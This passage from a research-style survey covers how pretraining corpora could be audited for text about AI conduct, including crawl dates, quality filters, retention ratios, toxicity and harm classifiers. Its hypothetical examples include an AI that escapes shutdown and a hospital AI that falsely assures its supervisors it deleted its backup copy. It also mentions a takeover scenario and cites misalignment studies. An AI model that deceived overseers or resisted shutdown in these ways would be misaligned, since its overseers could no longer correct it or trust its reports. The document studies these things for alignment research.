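Counting favourable and unfavourable words near an AI's name, as auditors do for social groups, would be of limited use. A critic may call HAL a brilliant and unforgettable villain, using positive words to praise a piece of fiction without approving of murder. In the sentence "unlike HAL 9000, the assistant admitted its mistake", HAL's name appears near a description of good behaviour, but the behaviour is the assistant's.

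The search also misses relevant text. Elazar and colleagues set up Elasticsearch to find exact matches only, so a search for an AI character's name would miss a page that calls it only "the ship's computer". Searching for more names would help with famous characters, but many stories about AI have characters that are unnamed or that nobody else has written about. Adding other search terms would find more of these stories, but it wouldn't separate the loyal AIs from the treacherous ones. The two hypothetical stories described earlier, in which one AI helps engineers shut it down and the other escapes, could both use the words "engineer", "server" and "shutdown" often.

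For this purpose, a string search collects candidates. A person or a model still has to read them, and the number of hits gives an idea of how much work that will be.

### Crawl dates and the arrival of chatbots

The date may be the most useful label that comes from counting for studying AI discourse, because public writing about AI changed abruptly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier text about AI includes novels, films, research papers and predictions. Later text also includes reviews of chatbots, complaints about them, news of their misbehaviour and many transcripts of their output.

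Corpora often include a crawl date for every page. Li and colleagues keep this date in the DCLM pool, along with the page's address. They used Common Crawl data from 2013 to 2022 and left out anything later, partly to exclude text written by language models. Their last snapshot is from about the first week of December 2022, so the pool can contain only the earliest reactions to ChatGPT.

Newer corpora include more recent text. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) starts from the DCLM pool's 89 snapshots and adds 12 more, the last from September 2024. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) covers 99 snapshots up to July 2024. Most of the pretraining text for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from 104 snapshots ending in December 2024. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) gives a date range of 2012 to 2024 for HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual corpus.

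| Corpus | Earliest crawl of web pages | Latest crawl of web pages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | April 2019 |
| DCLM pool | May 2013 | December 2022 |
| Dolma | January 2020 | February 2023 |
| Nemotron-CC | May 2013 | July 2024 |
| Essential-Web | May 2013 | September 2024 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 2012 | 2024 |
| Olmo 3 | May 2013 | December 2024 |

Soldaini and colleagues give Dolma's range as 2020-05 to 2023-06. These are Common Crawl snapshot names, which use the year and week, so the range ends in February 2023. Dolma's web pages therefore include about two months of writing after ChatGPT's release. Misreading "06" as June would make it seven.

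The dates can rule out some explanations of a model's behaviour. *AI 2027*, a takeover scenario that some people feared would help to fulfil itself, appeared in April 2025, too late to be in any of the corpora in the table. If a model trained only on one of these corpora behaves like the AI in that scenario, the behaviour must have another source.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is also limited in what it can show about real web text, because their models learned from DCLM and the AI discourse their filter removed was almost all older than ChatGPT. Removing it reduced misaligned answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the much larger body of writing since then would have a similar, worse or better effect on models. Training otherwise similar models on text about AI from before and after November 2022 could test this, although the two sets of text would differ in much more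 than their portrayal of AI.

### The difference between crawling and writing

A crawl date is the day a program saved a page, which may be long after the author wrote it. *Krutrim LLM* (2024) reports that about two billion of the roughly three billion pages in a typical Common Crawl snapshot had already appeared in earlier snapshots. A crawl date therefore gives only the latest date the page could have been written. A page crawled in 2021 must be older than ChatGPT, but one crawled in 2024 could still date from 2009.

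Deduplication makes a page's date more uncertain, because a surviving page could carry the date of any of its copies, depending on which one the builders keep. Hojel and colleagues removed repeated documents within each snapshot, then removed 45.6% of what remained as exact copies across snapshots. Recording the earliest date on which any identical copy appeared would help the study of AI discourse. This would miss some old pages, since a changed menu or a new advertisement can make two copies differ, but it would reuse a calculation that the builders already perform.

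Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of pages in C4 another way, by looking up when the Internet Archive, which has saved web pages since 1996, first recorded each of a million addresses from the corpus. By this estimate, 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable minority from 10 to 20 years before the crawl. However, the Archive had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes first saves a page many months after publication, which makes the text look too new. The method can also make a text look too old, because the text at an address may change, as it does on a newspaper's front page.

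Some corpora have no dates to correct. The Pile labels each document by source, such as Wikipedia or court opinions, but gives no web address or crawl date. In Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic text that a model generated from web pages. A crawl date for this text would show when the original page existed, but the model generated the wording later.

Raw Common Crawl snapshots cover later dates than any of these corpora. The 2026 audit of Chinese text sampled 1% of the Chinese content in each February snapshot from 2021 to 2026, about 10 GB a year. The auditors used the same method each year, so they could compare the results. The same design would suit AI discourse, provided that auditors first excluded pages already present in earlier snapshots. The crawler keeps saving old pages, which would otherwise hide much of the change.

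## Quality filters and the text they remove

Searches, source lists and dates describe the text that remains in a corpus after its builders have run quality filters. If those filters keep stories about AI at a different rate from other pages, they change the share of such stories in the training data before any auditor looks at the corpus.

### Rules about the form of a page

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes the rules for C4. C4's builders had found that most text in Common Crawl was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates rather than natural language. Besides applying the rules on punctuation, page length and obscene words described earlier, they dropped lines of fewer than three words and lines that mentioned Javascript, which were often warnings to enable it. They also dropped every page with a curly bracket, a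 character common in code and rare in prose, and kept only pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 99%. Under these rules, a good document has several complete English sentences, no code and no obscene words.

C4's curly-bracket rule removes a tutorial on building a chatbot if its sample code contains one curly bracket. The punctuation rule could remove most lines of a chat log, because people often type messages without a full stop. A short story in ordinary prose would pass both rules easily. The punctuation rule also removes the most text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which introduced the 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus, reports a test of C4's rules on the same 2019 crawl. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of tokens, against 2.8% for the curly-bracket rule.

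Soldaini and colleagues also used rules to judge quality in Dolma, most of them from Gopher, a 2021 language model by DeepMind. The rules check whether a page looks like prose, whatever its subject. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, and at least 80% of them must contain a letter. It must include at least two of eight common words, such as "the" and "with". Other rules drop pages that are nearly all bullet points or that repeat the same phrases too often. The Gopher rules flagged 15% of the web text, and a version of C4's punctuation rule flagged 23%.

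Dolma excludes Reddit posts and comments shorter than 500 characters, and comments with fewer than three upvotes. These filters would remove a two-line complaint that a chatbot had made something up, and a long comment making the same complaint if it had too few upvotes. Dolma also stores every post and comment as a separate document, because models trained on whole threads did worse on benchmarks. If one user posts a chatbot's answer and another replies that it is false, Dolma stores the answer and the correction as unrelated documents.

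### Classifiers trained on examples of good text

Many builders now use a classifier instead of rules, or after them. In the usual method, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the builder chooses a set of good text and trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web text. The builder then keeps the web pages that most resemble the good set, so "high quality" means similar to whatever the builder chose.

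For DCLM, Li and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that scores a page by the words and short phrases in it. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them a random sample of web pages and half the instructions, answers and Reddit explanations mentioned earlier, so it favours pages that read like helpful answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) contrasts that second half with the prose of an encyclopaedia or a book.

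Li and colleagues chose this set because their model scored 41.0 with it on the 22 tasks mentioned earlier, against 35.7 when Wikipedia served as the good text. They also asked a language model whether each page was helpful, but this gave worse results than the much simpler fastText classifier.

FineWeb's builders defined quality as educational value. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and prompted it to focus on knowledge taught in primary and middle school so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small model to copy the scores and kept the pages that it rated 3 or higher. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

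The small model reached an F1 score of 82% on pages held back for testing. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. But this test counted Llama's scores as correct, so it measures how well the small model copies Llama, not whether a teacher would agree. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise the score an educational classifier gives it. An encyclopaedia article about a murderous computer may therefore pass the filter even if the original story fails.

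### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues built a version of C4 without applying the list of obscene words. Their version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while the standard version has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. By these figures, the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

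Long pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough to exclude a page. The list includes "sex", so one use of the word would exclude an entire novel about an android. The filter probably removes a larger share of fiction about AI than of short news reports, although Dodge and colleagues did not check this.

When 100,000 of the documents the list removed were sorted into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Among 22 types of words for social identities, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to lead to removal. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

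Dodge and colleagues could not tell who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may often misjudge the dialect of a web page, but the gap is large. One likely cause is that a word list filters out reclaimed slurs along with slurs used as insults.

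"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" recommends against using blocklists to build corpora. It compares C4 with and without its blocklist filter, and the same method would work for AI discourse. An auditor could search both versions for fictional AIs and read the stories that appear only in the version without the blocklist.

### The retention ratio

Some filters keep most pages and others keep a tenth, so the share of a category that survives is hard to compare between them. The retention ratio corrects for this:

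retention ratio = P(kept | category) / P(kept)

The ratio is the share of the category's pages that the filter keeps, divided by the share of all pages that it keeps. A ratio above 1 means the category makes up more of the corpus after filtering than before, and a ratio below 1 means it makes up less.

Suppose a crawl has 1,000,000 pages, 2,000 of which portray an AI's behavior. A filter keeps 100,000 pages, including 500 of the AI pages. It has kept 25% of the AI pages and 10% of all pages, so the retention ratio is 2.5. The AI pages' share of the corpus has also risen by a factor of 2.5, from 0.2% to 0.5%, even though the filter removed 1,500 of them. These two factors are always equal, so an auditor can calculate the retention ratio from a category's share before and after filtering.

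The ratio can't exceed 1 / P(kept), which is 10 here, because a filter can at most keep every page in a category. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a set of English and French language models, reports a case that reaches the limit. The DCLM classifier placed every sample from two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of school mathematics, in its top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of pages makes them about 20 times as common. Li and colleagues did not design the classifier to find test questions, which shows that a filter can greatly concentrate a rare kind of text by accident.

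Builders often apply several filters in a row. The overall ratio is then the product of the ratios at each step, as long as each ratio covers only the pages that reached that step. For example, if rules halve the share of chat logs and a classifier later doubles it, the share ends up unchanged.

### Whose websites the filters keep

Web pages rarely identify their authors in a form that a program can use. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. From each "about" page they extracted the site's subject, whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, the person's occupation and the country. They then ran ten filters on a different, randomly chosen page from each site.

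Four of the filters checked whether a page was in English, and the other six measured quality. One of the six was the set of Gopher rules, and the other five scored pages by their resemblance to text such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users had linked to. For these five, Lucy and colleagues checked which sites would survive if a builder kept the top 10% of pages, so a group's retention ratio is its survival rate divided by 10%.

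The filter based on Reddit links kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, 3.2 times the rate for all pages. It kept pages from game developers at 4.3 times the overall rate, those from software engineers at 3.4 times, and those from sites about writing and books at 2.0 times. Many pages from estate agents and home inspectors were among the lowest scoring. The Gopher rules had milder effects. They removed about 28% of all pages, 47% of those from women's fashion sites and 19% of those from legal sites, so they kept fashion pages at roughly 0.7 times the overall rate and legal pages at roughly 1.1 times.

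Most filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay editors. Geography mattered mainly for the English filters. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because filters misclassified foreign names as foreign text. The quality classifiers worked partly as topic filters, since a site's subject generally had a stronger effect than its location or type of owner.

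Software engineers and journalists probably write a good deal about AI, so these results suggest that some AI discourse scores well on such filters. The evidence is indirect, because an engineer's website may never mention AI, and a forum's "about" page describes its owner, not the people who post. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter separately, before the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers came out.

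### How filters change the mix of topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues did examine those two classifiers. They labelled the topic and format of every page in a corpus of 200 billion tokens, which they had already cleaned with rules and deduplicated. They then used each classifier to select the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens. The table shows, for some categories, the share of tokens before selection and the retention ratios.

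| Topic or format | Share before selection | Ratio, FineWeb-Edu | Ratio, DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| News articles | 9.0% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |

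The two classifiers often have opposite effects. Creative writing makes up 5.4% of the DCLM selection and 1.3% of the FineWeb-Edu selection. FineWeb-Edu's low ratio for entertainment, which includes films and television, is unsurprising because the filter selects for school lessons. DCLM's low ratio for news may come from its training examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that news-style text is common in the random web pages the classifier learned to reject and largely absent from the examples it learned to accept.

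Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each classifier's benefit comes from this change in the mix. For each classifier, they built a dataset of randomly chosen pages with the same proportions of topics and formats as the classifier's selection, then trained models with about a billion parameters. Models trained on the unfiltered corpus averaged 51.6% on nine tasks, and those trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection averaged 54.2%. Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions gave 53.8%, recovering 84% of the gain. For DCLM, the same method recovered only 35%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to help mostly by favouring certain kinds of page, while DCLM's seems to depend more on which pages it picks within each kind.

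The 84% is a share of the improvement in test scores, not of the pages selected. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's actual selection was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text than the model trained on random pages in the same proportions, so the two sets must have differed in ways that the topic and format labels miss. Those differences could include how the pages portray AI, which the nine tasks would be unlikely to detect.

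### The missing ratio for AI discourse

No published study appears to have measured the retention ratio for fiction, forum posts or chat logs about AI. The ratios for whole formats are a poor substitute. DCLM's classifier increases the share of creative writing by a factor of 2.9, but that category also contains poems, song lyrics and romances. Because the classifier selects heavily within each format, the ratio for stories about AI could be well above or below 2.9.

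The effect of filters on chat logs is even harder to predict. The DCLM classifier was trained on conversations with a chatbot, so it would probably give chatbot transcripts high scores. The DCLM pool can contain few of these transcripts because it ends just after ChatGPT's release, but the effect could be large if builders used the classifier on later crawls. However, rules such as C4's, which delete short lines and lines without a full stop, would tend to remove text from the same transcripts.

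The closest available figure comes from Tice and colleagues, whose keyword filter flagged 9.3% of DCLM text as AI discourse. That text had presumably already passed the quality classifier, and the share before the classifier is unknown, so we can't calculate how much the classifier changed it. AI discourse would have made up about 3% of the earlier text if the classifier changed its share by the same factor as creative writing's, or about 23% if by the same factor as news's. Their experiments therefore tested the effect of AI discourse that had passed one particular filter. FineWeb-Edu's filter might have left a different mixture, with more research papers and fewer stories.

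An auditor could measure the ratio with fairly little work by taking a random sample of pages from before the quality filter, labelling the ones that portray an AI's conduct, and running the filter on the whole sample. In the hypothetical crawl of 1,000,000 pages, the 95% margin of error on the ratio of 2.5 would be about 0.2. With a tenth as many pages it would be about 0.6, which is still small enough to show that the filter keeps AI pages at a higher rate than other pages.

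The labels wouldn't have to be perfect. If the auditor's classifier missed a third of AI pages, equally often among kept and removed pages, the ratio would stay the same. But if the classifier did worse on the badly written pages that quality filters tend to remove, it would undercount the AI pages lost to filtering and make the ratio look too high.

A single ratio for all AI pages could also hide the change that matters most for a model's dispositions. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 AI pages show an AI behaving badly and 800 show one behaving well, and that the filter keeps 400 of the bad examples and 100 of the good ones. The overall ratio is still 2.5, but it is 3.3 for the bad examples and 1.25 for the good ones. The bad examples rise from 60% of the AI pages to 80%, even though the filter has no rule about AI.

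## Toxicity, personal data and mentions of social groups

Quality filters score pages on how they are written. Auditors and corpus builders also look for text that could hurt someone, such as insults, private details, hostile remarks about a social group or instructions for a crime. Labels for such text depend more on meaning than quality scores do, so they might seem able to separate stories about loyal AIs from stories about treacherous ones.

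### Toxic language

Elazar and colleagues looked for toxic language with a classifier and a word list. The classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, classifies each sentence separately, and a document counts as toxic if any of its sentences does. The word list contains potentially offensive words, and a document counts as toxic if any of them appears in it.

According to the paper's summary, the classifier classified between 1% and 16.5% of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus, and the word list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. The full results give a slightly higher figure for one corpus, 17.0%. The table shows four of the ten corpora.

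| Corpus | Toxic by classifier | Toxic by word list | Median document length |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 5.8% | 0.01% | 227 tokens |
| OpenWebText (web pages linked from Reddit) | 16.5% | 13.8% | 634 tokens |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 9.6% | 17.0% | 4,582 tokens |
| The Stack (computer code) | 1.2% | 1.9% | 430 tokens |

C4's builders had already removed pages that contained obscene words, so a second word list finds almost nothing there. The classifier still labels about one page in 17 as toxic. Elazar and colleagues think it may detect subtler hostility than a list can. They checked their personal-data detectors by hand but report no such check for toxicity, so the classifier may also be wrong about many of those pages.

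Scientific papers rank as the most toxic text by word list, probably because they are long and a single listed word is enough to flag a document, as with C4's blocklist. Per token, though, OpenWebText has about 3.5 times as many offensive words as peS2o. The classifier is also more likely to mislabel long documents. If it wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000, it will mislabel about 1% of harmless ten-sentence pages and 18% of harmless 200-sentence pages.

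Soldaini and colleagues used a similar method to filter Dolma. They trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit material, on a public collection of online comments that people labelled for toxicity. Each classifier scores every sentence from 0 to 1, and the filter deletes sentences that score above a threshold.

Soldaini and colleagues tried two thresholds for Dolma's toxicity filters. At 0.4, the filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and at 0.0004 they removed 29.1% to 34.9%. The lower threshold generally gave better benchmark scores, but Soldaini and colleagues chose 0.4 because the lower one would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens.

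Deleting single sentences can also change a story. If an AI character makes a crude threat and then apologises, the filter may delete the threat and keep the apology. Soldaini and colleagues judged the filter by benchmark scores, which would not reveal such changes.

### Polite deception and angry complaints

Suppose that in a short story, an AI manages a hospital's records. Its supervisors ask it to delete its backup copy. It thanks them for their trust and falsely assures them that it has done so. Nobody finds out, and the story ends with a party in the AI's honour. Now suppose a traveller writes a forum post calling an airline's chatbot a useless piece of garbage, with several swear words, because it refused to change another passenger's booking.

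A toxicity classifier would probably pass the story, in which an AI successfully deceives the people in charge of it, and flag the post, in which a chatbot does what it should. Dolma's filter would keep the whole story but delete the angriest sentences from the post.

A toxicity score sometimes reflects an AI's bad behaviour, as in a transcript where a chatbot abuses its user, but it usually reflects the writer's language, whatever the AI does. Filtering by toxicity could therefore bias a corpus. If people swear more when they describe an AI that lied to them than when they describe one that helped, the filter will remove some of the disapproval of AI misconduct and keep the calmer accounts. An auditor could test this guess by comparing the retention ratios of approving and disapproving pages.

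### Personal data

Detectors for personal data usually rely on regular expressions, which specify patterns of characters to search for. The phone number pattern that Elazar and colleagues used matches three digits followed by four, optionally preceded by a three-digit area code. A second step discards a match if "ISBN", "DOI" or "#" appears within 50 characters, because the number is then probably a book or document reference.

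To estimate how many matches were real, they multiplied the total number of matches by the precision in the sample they had checked by hand:

estimated real items = matches × precision

For phone numbers in RedPajama, precision was 94%, so about 70 million of the 74.7 million matches were phone numbers. In LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, precision was 7%, so about one million of the 14.7 million matches were phone numbers. Many captions contain product codes and other long numbers, and one false match was the reference number of a property for sale. The detector for IP addresses wrongly flagged 11.5.6.1, a section of New Jersey's administrative code, as an IP address.

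The precision figures are uncertain where matches were rare. Precision was 100% for phone numbers in S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers, but the sample contained only one match.

Soldaini and colleagues also used regular expressions for Dolma because running a model over so much text would have taken too much compute. They replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders on web pages that contained five or fewer (0.02% of documents), and removed pages that contained more (another 0.001%). On Reddit, where posts are short, they removed any post that contained one. They chose these three types because they judged that a program could detect them with high precision, but Elazar and colleagues found that at most 56% of the IP addresses they checked in any corpus were real.

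This method cannot be adapted directly to AI conduct, because lies have no standard form as phone numbers do. Even a phone number pattern cannot distinguish a chat log in which an assistant gives out a stranger's number from a plumber's contact page. The way Elazar and colleagues checked their detectors is more useful. They found that the same pattern was right 94% of the time in one corpus and 7% in another, so a classifier for AI conduct that works on news articles would need to be checked again before being used on fiction or forum posts.

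### Sentiment around the names of groups

Elazar and colleagues also measured how each corpus treats social groups. They made a list of terms for gender, religion and race, such as "she", the names of major religions, and combinations of a racial term with "man", "woman" or "people". A program found every sentence containing one of these terms and gave the sentence a sentiment score, which is positive for favourable wording and negative for unfavourable wording. They then averaged the scores for each term:

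average sentiment of a term = sum of the scores of all sentences containing it / number of those sentences

Sentiment was neutral or slightly positive for most terms, but terms that included "black" scored more negatively than the rest in every corpus. Gao and colleagues had earlier used a different but also reasonable method and found slightly negative sentiment for most terms in the Pile. Elazar and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier audit scored only the words that most often appeared near each term, whereas theirs scored whole sentences.

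Of the methods in existing audits, this comes closest to measuring how a corpus portrays AI. If "AI", "robot" and "chatbot" replaced the identity terms, the same program might show that one website's text about AI is warmer than another's, or that the tone changed after 2022. But scoring whole sentences would often misjudge an AI's conduct, just as counting favourable words near HAL 9000's name would.

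| Sentence | Likely sentiment | The AI's conduct | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful, the chatbot has invented another brilliant court case for me." | Positive | Bad | The writer is being ironic |
| "The robot smiled warmly and promised the happy crew that the airlock was safe." | Positive | Bad, if a later page reveals that the airlock was open | The story describes a lie as its victims hear it |
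| "The AI stayed with the terrified, grieving family until help came." | Negative | Good | The negative words describe the family |

Identity terms cause some of these problems too, but fiction makes them worse for text that mentions AI. Much writing about AI describes systems that never existed, and readers often don't learn the truth about a character until the end of a story. A program that scores one sentence at a time cannot connect a promise about an airlock with a later scene in which the crew suffocates.

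Like any string search, the program also misses relevant text. A story may call its AI "she" or use a name after the first mention, so the sentences that describe the AI's worst acts may contain none of the search terms.

Averaging sentiment scores also hides differences between corpora. A corpus of bland product descriptions and a corpus split evenly between adoring and horrified stories could both average near zero. A sentiment model that identifies whom each remark is about would fix some of these errors. But it would still measure whether the writer likes the AI, and people can like an AI character that is charming but dishonest.

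### Harm taxonomies for web pages

Since 2025, researchers have sorted web text into broader sets of harms. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses five: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. It labels each page as safe, topical or toxic for each harm. Topical pages, such as a news report on a riot, discuss the harm without promoting it, while toxic pages promote it.

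They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to assign these labels to a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic and 3.4% topical, compared with 3.9% and 10.6% of the FineWeb pages. FineWeb has a larger share of news and health pages and fewer shopping sites, which probably explains much of the difference in topical pages.

The distinction between topical and toxic resembles stance, because it separates describing something from endorsing it, and it is hard to draw. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, the GPT-4o prompt identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall. For hate and violence, precision fell to 73% and recall to 61%. Mendu and colleagues attribute this drop to pages that report a hateful statement without supporting it. They also trained a distilled classifier, HarmFormer, to copy the prompt's labels. Measured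 against those labels, its precision on hate and violence was only 59% and its recall 44%. Stance towards AI would be similarly hard to label in a news report that quotes a chatbot's lies at length.

The three labels would also need new definitions. Mendu and colleagues base them on the writer's intention, such as whether a page encourages readers to harm themselves. Intention matters less for a story about a treacherous AI, because a novelist who means no harm may describe a successful deception in detail.

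*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines two labels, one of which is a safety score from 0 to 5. A page scores 0 if it has no profanity, violence, references to illegal activity or other inappropriate content. Moderate violence scores 3, detailed advice that could lead to harm scores 4, and hate speech or violent threats score 5. The rater gives the highest score that applies. To label a whole corpus, Maini and colleagues ran a language model and a smaller classifier and kept the higher of the two scores, so that fewer harmful pages would pass as safe. This also gives more harmless pages high scores.

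This scale could rank stories about AI in the wrong order. A story in which an AI rescues someone from a beating might score 3 for violence, while the story about the hospital AI that lies to its supervisors might score 0.

Jokes about the end of the world could also cause errors. One model that Maini and colleagues tested gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses by a student who hoped for a career in AI and robotics. The article opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire, which the model flagged as a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". They found that models from the same family often overrated harm, and used a different model.

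Their other label is a count of harmful phrases, which they propose that builders publish with every new corpus as part of a "data safety report card". It covers 14 categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- defamation, elections, privacy and intellectual property
- specialised advice, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content
- hate, indiscriminate weapons and code interpreter abuse

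Each category has its own list of phrases. Many of these phrases also appear in harmless text, so the counts are easy to misread. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline" and "give up", so advice to call a suicide hotline and never give up would add two to the count. The defamation list includes "fake news".

Code interpreter abuse is the category closest to AI conduct. Its phrases include "escape sandbox", "disable safeguards" and "privilege escalation", which could appear in a story about an AI that breaks out of its restrictions, but could just as well appear in a security manual or a news report about a human hacker. The count does not distinguish between AI and human actors.

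Two 2026 taxonomies come from outside the study of training corpora. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of tools that supervise chatbots, covers 11 harms: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harm to minors, harmful manipulation, hate speech, illegal activities, integrity and quality, physical harm, privacy, self-harm and sexual content. It draws partly on a European code of practice for AI companies but omits one risk the code names, loss of control over AI, as not applicable to the tools it evaluates.

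*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a taxonomy of harms from AI that a language model derived from Reddit posts by merging about 43,000 concepts into defined categories. The model then assigns each post one or more categories based on its full text. The taxonomy fully covers 13 of the 24 entries in an expert taxonomy of AI risks from MIT and partly covers another eight. A similar method could produce categories for AI discourse in a web corpus, but a harm from AI doesn't always reflect the AI's disposition. For example, someone can lose a job to an AI that behaves well, and an AI may deceive its makers without hurting anyone.

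| Taxonomy | Text it labels | Does any category concern AI conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Mendu and colleagues, five harms | Web pages | No |
| Maini and colleagues, safety score and 14 categories | Web pages | No, though some phrases for code interpreter abuse could describe it |
| *BELLS-O*, 11 harms | Requests to chatbots and their replies | No; it leaves out loss of control |
| *Move Fast and Mend Things*, harms from AI | Reddit posts | Indirectly, through the harm that people report |

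### Why harm labels may still matter

The experiments with bad medical and financial advice showed that a category of text can affect an AI's dispositions without mentioning AI. Such advice gets a 4 on Maini and colleagues' safety score if it is detailed enough to cause harm. Their phrase list for specialised advice would probably miss it, since few people who give bad advice call it "unlicensed advice" or a "secret remedy".

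Toxic text might also teach a model a harmful persona, a character that it can later play. Researchers could investigate this by tracing persona features inside the model back to documents. A test by Mendu and colleagues provides only weak evidence that this happens. They had six models continue the openings of web pages. When the opening was not toxic, about 12% of continuations were toxic. When the opening was toxic, 76% of results were toxic, but they labelled the opening and continuation together, so a harmless continuation could still count as toxic. A model that continues a hateful page in the same style may also only be predicting text well, without any tendency to be hateful elsewhere.

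Harmful text may affect a model's dispositions, but the evidence on removing it is mixed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on toxicity-filtered text produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it.

Maini and colleagues tested removal on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After safety training, all of the models refused nearly every harmful request. Maini and colleagues then trained them on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

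| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages, plus safer rewrites of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on those dialogues | 20.0% |

Removing every page with a score above 0 made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The larger improvements came from text they added. Some of that text is close to AI discourse, because the dialogues began as exchanges between a user and an assistant, though the words "user" and "assistant" were often replaced with names or occupations. The experiment therefore combines two effects, exposure to harmful subjects and examples of good conduct.

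Maini and colleagues also used harm labels to mark text rather than remove it. During pretraining, they inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, so that markers made up about 5% of its length. When the finished model writes, a program looks one step ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the marker. This reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only in post-training. A corpus builder could mark stories about AI misconduct in the same way, but Maini and colleagues did not try this. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety data generally helps more when added early, either at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

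*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) makes the most direct argument for keeping toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that built DCLM, trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step.

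Their explanation depends on how a model represents ideas. Inside a model, an idea such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more ideas than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of idea *i* as its greatest overlap with any other idea:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of idea *i*. The value is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, adding more examples of a rare pattern made it less entangled. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should represent toxicity more separately, and developers could suppress it with less damage to everything else.

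They tested this by steering, which means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan text | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model before steering and much less toxic after it. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model and better at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering harmed its predictions more than the C4 model's. The 4chan text also lowered toxicity after training on pairs of better and worse replies, from 38.9 to 27.5, but the gain after training on example conversations was less than two points.

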